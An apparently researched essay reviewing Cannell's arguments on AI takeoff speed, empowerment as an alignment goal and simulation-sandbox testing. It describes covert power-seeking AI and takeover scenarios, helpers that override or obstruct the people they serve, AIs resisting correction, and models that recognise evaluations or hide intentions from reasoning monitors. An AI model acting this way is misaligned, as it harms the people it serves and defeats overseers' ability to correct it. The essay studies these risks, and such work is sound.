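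This explains why humans pulled ahead, but it doesn't rule out something similar happening again. One commenter noted that people probably had language long before farming or the industrial revolution, both of which sped up progress without any change to the brain. Another observed that language carries only a small part of what an expert knows, whereas an AI could copy a whole trained mind. Cannell replied that the most efficient future hardware will make such copying difficult. But he also forecasts that the first AGIs will run on GPUs, and copying a network between GPUs is easy.

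### Days or months

Overall, Cannell considers fast foom "possible but unlikely". He says he can't share all his evidence, because explaining it would amount to helping people design AGI. He has found possible software gains of a few orders of magnitude, but thinks much of that improvement is needed just to reach powerful AGI.

Byrnes has a similar view of the brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a June 2025 post, he argued that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models lack it. He expects someone to find it and then go from unimpressive results to superintelligence very quickly, using little computing power and possibly without any self-improvement. A commenter doubted this because several rival designs have matched the transformer but none has clearly beaten it, which suggests that most progress comes from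 scale. Another replied that all those designs might share the same weakness.

Much of this disagreement is about whether hardware or ideas are scarcer. Cannell has written that "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not." If he is right, researchers will find the necessary algorithms about as soon as they can afford to run them, and AGI will start out expensive and improve gradually. Byrnes points out that Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a useful method for reasoning about probabilities, only in 1982, though it isn't clear why nobody could have done so decades earlier. He would not be surprised by a gap of 10 or 20 years between affordable hardware and AGI. After such a gap, many chips that could run the first AGI would already exist.

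Several other critics reject the idea of foom within days but still expect fast progress. One commenter predicted that software would improve about a hundredfold over 6 to 12 months, give or take a factor of ten, with people and AIs working together on each new generation. Cannell agreed with much of a similar scenario, but expected large training runs to keep slowing progress. A hundredfold gain in a year wouldn't be foom as he defines it, but it would leave governments and safety researchers very little time.

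### The forecasts in late 2026

The evidence since then favours the months-long version. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been below 4 percent.

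Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

This shows that the feedback loop behind foom has begun, but a factor of 1.7 is far from an explosion, and the rest is a forecast. In the same group's *AI 2027* scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

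A takeoff over months may not be safe either. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated takeoff speeds with Yudkowsky in 2021, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is better evidence about the power of many copies. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of continuous work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. The company denies seeing that work.

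This is roughly how Cannell expected AI to overtake people, with many agents working in parallel. It also supports his critics, who said that enough copies could achieve superhuman results without superhuman efficiency. The agents solved a mathematical problem and did not redesign themselves, so this is not an example of foom. Computers can also check a proof quickly, while testing an idea in AI research often requires training a new model.

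Cannell's forecast of a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032 looks good, and perhaps a little cautious. His doubt that transformers were the final design is harder to judge, because developers have mostly changed how they train and use transformers rather than replacing them. He also predicted that AGI would need about as much training computation as GPT-4. Companies have since trained models with much more, and Lifland and colleagues still expect to wait for an AI that can replace researchers. His estimate therefore looks too low for current methods, though a better algorithm could still prove it right.

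There has also been no foom since 2023, and Cannell counts each year without it as evidence for his view. This evidence is fairly weak so far, since Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI that can do AI research at least as well as people can.

### The danger without foom

Cannell expects AIs in data centres to take over most well-paid intellectual work, while people remain useful for a long time as efficient, general-purpose robots. If AI does cause human extinction, he thinks it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting people economically, until they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive. He also expects AIs that seek power to act covertly, since they don't age and can wait.

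A commenter found this little comfort, because a slow takeoff could still kill people. Cannell thinks the speed matters because a slow takeoff would give people time to see alignment methods fail and correct them, whereas foom might allow only one attempt.

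## Aligning AI through empowerment and simulated worlds

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell proposes a design for developers to test and correct in that time (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment"). The AI's goal would be to empower people. Developers would build in this goal by imitating the way Cannell thinks human instincts attach to learned concepts, and they would raise and test the AI in a simulated world before releasing anything.

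### Empowerment in bits

The measure comes from *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. They treat the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information the agent could send through it:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses after them, and I is their mutual information, the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two results has an empowerment of one bit.

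When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on an open grid that can stay where it is or move to any of four neighbouring squares can reach 5 squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 squares (3.7 bits), and in five steps 61 (5.9 bits). A nearby box that can't be moved blocks some routes and lowers the five-step figure very slightly. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can also change where the box ends up. A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can't affect what happens.

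Cannell prefers to measure an agent's influence over the state of the world rather than over its own senses. Otherwise the agent could score highly by standing in front of a mirror.

### Whose empowerment?

Nearly all long-term goals are easier to reach with health, knowledge, money and allies, so the early stages of most long-term plans look alike. This is called instrumental convergence, and AI safety researchers usually treat it as a danger because an AI with almost any goal would seek power. Cannell thinks it could also help, because if people's long-term plans converge on power too, an AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value. "It simply needs to empower us," he writes, and people can then pursue whatever they turn out to want. He adds that human values will change, so an AI that locked in a slightly wrong version of them could be disastrous.

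He also argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would work in almost the same way. Any capable AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and people. A selfish AI would use this model to predict its own future state and estimate how much power it will have, while an altruistic AI would do the same for others. Cannell infers that any reason why human-empowering AI can't work is probably also a reason why power-seeking AI can't work.

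The selfish and altruistic cases may not be so symmetrical. A selfish AI that misjudges its own power will fail at something and can learn from that. If an altruistic AI misjudges a person's power, it harms that person and may get no signal that anything went wrong.

This convergence depends on how patient the agent is. Say an agent multiplies the value of anything a year away by β, anything two years away by β², and so on. Cannell writes in a comment that, in the limit as β approaches 1, the best plan for gaining power becomes the same as the best plan for achieving the agent's real goals. If β is 0.99, something a century away still counts for more than a third of its full value, but if β is 0.9, it counts for less than a thirty-thousandth, and the agent has little reason to save up power for it.

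Cannell refers to "convergence theorems" here. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) relies on one such theorem and describes it more cautiously. In worlds with certain symmetries, most possible goals favour actions that keep more options open, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular goal. Human values are a particular set of goals, so the theorem makes empowerment a sensible default but doesn't show that empowerment can substitute for human values.

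Cannell concedes that if selfish and altruistic AIs both begin by gathering resources, nobody can tell them apart by what they say or do. He suggests they might diverge over uploading (copying human minds into computers), which a selfish AI probably wouldn't support. That would be very late to find out, which is one reason he wants to test AI in simulations first.

### Helpers that don't know the goal

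Franzmeyer and colleagues built a simple version of an altruistic agent. Their helper tries to maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach, without knowing what the leader wants. In one grid world, the helper learns to stand on a switch that holds a door open, because the leader can't get to an apple otherwise. In another, the reward lies at the end of a tunnel. A helper that plans far enough ahead gets out of the way, but one with a short planning horizon blocks the tunnel, because a leader in a dead end has fewer options. Cannell reports both results. The second is a small example of what his critics fear, an AI that keeps people from what they want in order to preserve their options.

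Ignoring a person's goals makes the most sense when the helper would otherwise guess them wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person surrounded on four sides by blocks that only a helper could move. A helper that chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, got the person to the goal every time, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't one of its options, the success rate fell to 55 percent, because the helper sometimes put a block on top of the goal. A helper that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps on average.

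Du and colleagues also gave people a software copilot for *Lunar Lander*, a difficult spacecraft-landing game. The copilot's reward was the game's ordinary reward plus the player's estimated empowerment multiplied by a weight. With a suitable weight, the copilot steadied the craft and players landed more often. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

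A commenter under Cannell's post took this as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replied that the weight just needed tuning, and that the game was too short for convergence, since landing safely would be the most empowering choice on a long mission with limited fuel. He is probably right about the lander. But the researchers could tell the weight was wrong because they knew the player wanted to land, and Cannell's AI is supposed to work without anyone specifying what people want.

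Exact empowerment is very hard to compute except in very simple environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, therefore measures how much influence the person's actual actions have, rather than the most influence they could have. The helper learns to predict future states and earns a reward when knowing the person's latest action improves the prediction.

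Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps programmers. They reasoned that people have little influence while typing predictable code, so they trained the assistant to write only that code and stop where a real choice begins. Eighteen people tried it, preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often. This is good evidence that an assistant should leave decisions to its user. It provides little evidence about Cannell's larger claim, because the method measures how predictable text is rather than how much power anyone will have in ten years.

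Helping one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a grid world in which a helper served a single user. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference helper, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds. The loss was a side effect of helping the user, as when a scheduling assistant books all the best meeting rooms for a manager and leaves the rest of the office with worse ones.

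Cannell expects that an AI serving all of humanity would avoid this, but he leaves open how to add up different people's power and says that doing so may require some solution to the problem of governance. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a formula that combines power fairly across a population and over time. The formula requires a model of how people behave given their goals, which is some of the knowledge about people that Cannell hoped to do without.

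### Power that nobody may spend

Byrnes accepts that people want power, but thinks they want it mostly as a means to things like friendship, beauty and fun. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he argues that an AI whose goal is for people to be powerful in the future has no reason to let them "cash in" that power for the things they value, since they would have less of it afterwards. It would also have a reason to stop them wanting to cash it in. For example, if a system of automated contracts managed cooperation better than trust does, the AI might introduce it and remove people's capacity for friendship. People would then be more powerful but would have lost something they cared about.

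In a comment on Cannell's post, Byrnes compared two ways for an AI to spend a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, or it could brainwash that person into being hungrier for power. Both would leave the person more powerful for life, and he couldn't see how the empowerment formula would distinguish between them. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could gather wealth more effectively by doing it itself than by changing people, and that it would have to preserve a person's identity for the power to count as theirs. Another commenter replied that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything about the person that it didn't cover.

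A third commenter criticized the formula itself. An AI could seat a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The channel capacity would be huge because the person's actions would affect so much, but the person couldn't use that influence to get anything they wanted. Cannell's post discusses a related flaw. Anyone could in principle type a password that unlocks billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure counts that money as already theirs. He suggests counting only what a person could realistically work out how to do. That might deal with the box as well, but it would make the measure much more complicated than the one researchers have tested.

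Cannell's main reply to Byrnes is that empowerment only needs to cover the long term. The AI would learn people's short-term values directly, which he thinks is much easier, and would also learn how they weigh the present against the future. He says this is why his title includes "almost". He also suggests giving the AI a goal with a fixed date. If developers built it to maximise human empowerment in 2048, its goal wouldn't depend on how people used their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that an AI with that goal wouldn't have the problem he had raised.

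The fixed date seems to be the best of these replies, although the AI would still want people to save as much as possible until then. Cannell prefers a continuous schedule, which brings back part of the conflict. His other reply requires the AI to learn human values after all. It is also unclear where the short term ends, because friendship matters to people today and will still matter in fifty years. Byrnes suspects that once an AI has learned enough of what people value, the empowerment goal will be unnecessary or even harmful.

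A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do about a person who decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell replied that an AI devoted to that one person would never want them to give up, though by then they might be too powerful for its wishes to matter. He later argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide. His example was Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to step in, and even after it he would probably accept a cure. The example is persuasive about illness, but JenniferRM had described a considered decision, and another commenter noted that several countries allow euthanasia.

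JenniferRM argued more broadly that an AI's design has failed if people have to overpower or bargain with it to get something they might legitimately want. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. Cannell considers this useful only if the AI starts out with the wrong goal. The goal has needed many repairs so far, so that possibility seems like a good reason to want corrigibility.

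### Attaching the goal to a learned concept

Even a perfect formula would be useless unless developers could build it into the AI. A learning system forms its own concept of other people and what they want, and nobody knows in advance which of its billions of connections will encode that concept.

Cannell thinks evolution faced the same problem and solved it by what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. A baby is born with a crude face detector that responds to little more than a smiley face. As the cortex learns to recognise real faces, some of its circuits become active at the same time as the crude detector. The brain connects circuits that are active together, which links the inborn instinct to a much better concept of a face than the genes could have specified. Cannell explains empathy in a similar way, with inborn circuits that respond to signs of emotion such as facial expressions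 and tone of voice. The method can go wrong if early experience is unusual, as when a young animal imprints on the wrong species.

As a shortcut, developers could train a first generation of agents in a simulation, search their networks for the circuits that represent what others want, and use them as the inborn detector in the next generation. Each new agent would start out seeking its own empowerment, because Cannell thinks it needs that drive to learn anything complicated, and would become altruistic as it matured. He admits that the timing is tricky, since an agent that changes too early may not learn enough, and one that changes too late is both powerful and selfish before it does.

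Byrnes works on the same problem and thinks Cannell is on the right track, but says he will remain very concerned until someone shows him the exact proxy. A proxy could fail, for example, if it makes an agent feel bad when it notices that someone is helpless, because the agent could fix the feeling by helping, by not thinking about the person, or by deciding that the person doesn't count. Byrnes also doubts that an AI's concept of empowerment would extend to unfamiliar situations, since he himself has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle.

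Cannell's optimism rests largely on evolution's success in getting most animals to reproduce. He argues that animals driven only by empowerment would hoard food and rarely raise young, so evolution added lust, parental love and empathy. He writes, "If evolution could succeed at approximate alignment, then so can we." He returned to the claim in a 2023 post, *Evolution Solved Alignment*.

The comparison with evolution is only partly reassuring. Evolution could proceed through many failures because animals with the wrong drives left fewer descendants, but developers would need a way to fail safely many times. Cannell also notes that educated people in rich countries are having fewer children, which suggests that even a well-tested solution can drift from its original goal when conditions change.

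### Raising AI in a simulated world

Cannell proposes testing AI agents in a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. The agents would be born and raised in a virtual world with roughly ancient technology, and would have no words for computers or simulations. Magic would replace advanced technology, so that the agents could still invent things and gain dangerous powers. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most advanced would be as rich as the world of *The Matrix*.

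Panels of human judges would watch the agents and rate how well each one served the others' interests. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts. The agents wouldn't know about the judges or get feedback from them, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. Cannell similarly worries that an agent that expects a god to reward kindness might be kind only for the reward, so he wants to design worlds whose religions don't judge altruism.

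In a final test for the most promising agents, the winner of a long struggle would gain enough magic to either sacrifice its own life to revive all the others and empower them permanently, or sacrifice theirs to rule forever. The developers could also copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask which of those worlds they would choose to live in.

*Blog post review*, an independent assessment from November 2022, calls the simbox idea valuable but doubts that developers could afford it. A small simulated village might be enough to expose a psychopathic AI, but a much larger society would be needed to show how an AI treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an AI seem less ambitious than it would be in ours. A larger, more realistic world costs more and gives the AI more chances to notice that something is wrong.

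Byrnes strongly supports simbox testing as an extra layer of protection, but he thinks the ignorance that keeps the agents from escaping also makes them different from any AI that people would use. A training method that produces a kind agent in a world of magic could produce a dangerous one in a world of computers. Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned as people born in the year 0, so a good method should work in both worlds.

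This reply is hard to reconcile with his own claim that training data matters most in determining what an AI becomes. The simbox tests designs, not individual agents, and the AI that developers finally release would come from a new training run on real-world data.

Today's models don't meet Cannell's conditions, because they are trained on internet text that covers computers and probably AI safety tests. He warned against putting such an AI in a simbox, because knowledge of simulations could spoil the test. Recent models sometimes recognise evaluations. Models trained against monitors that read their reasoning can also learn to hide their intentions, which is a problem for judges who rely on reading an agent's thoughts.

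A company could still train separate agents on restricted data and use them to compare training methods. But it would have to keep most human writing out of that data, and Cannell's argument that AI will think like people depends on AI learning from that writing.
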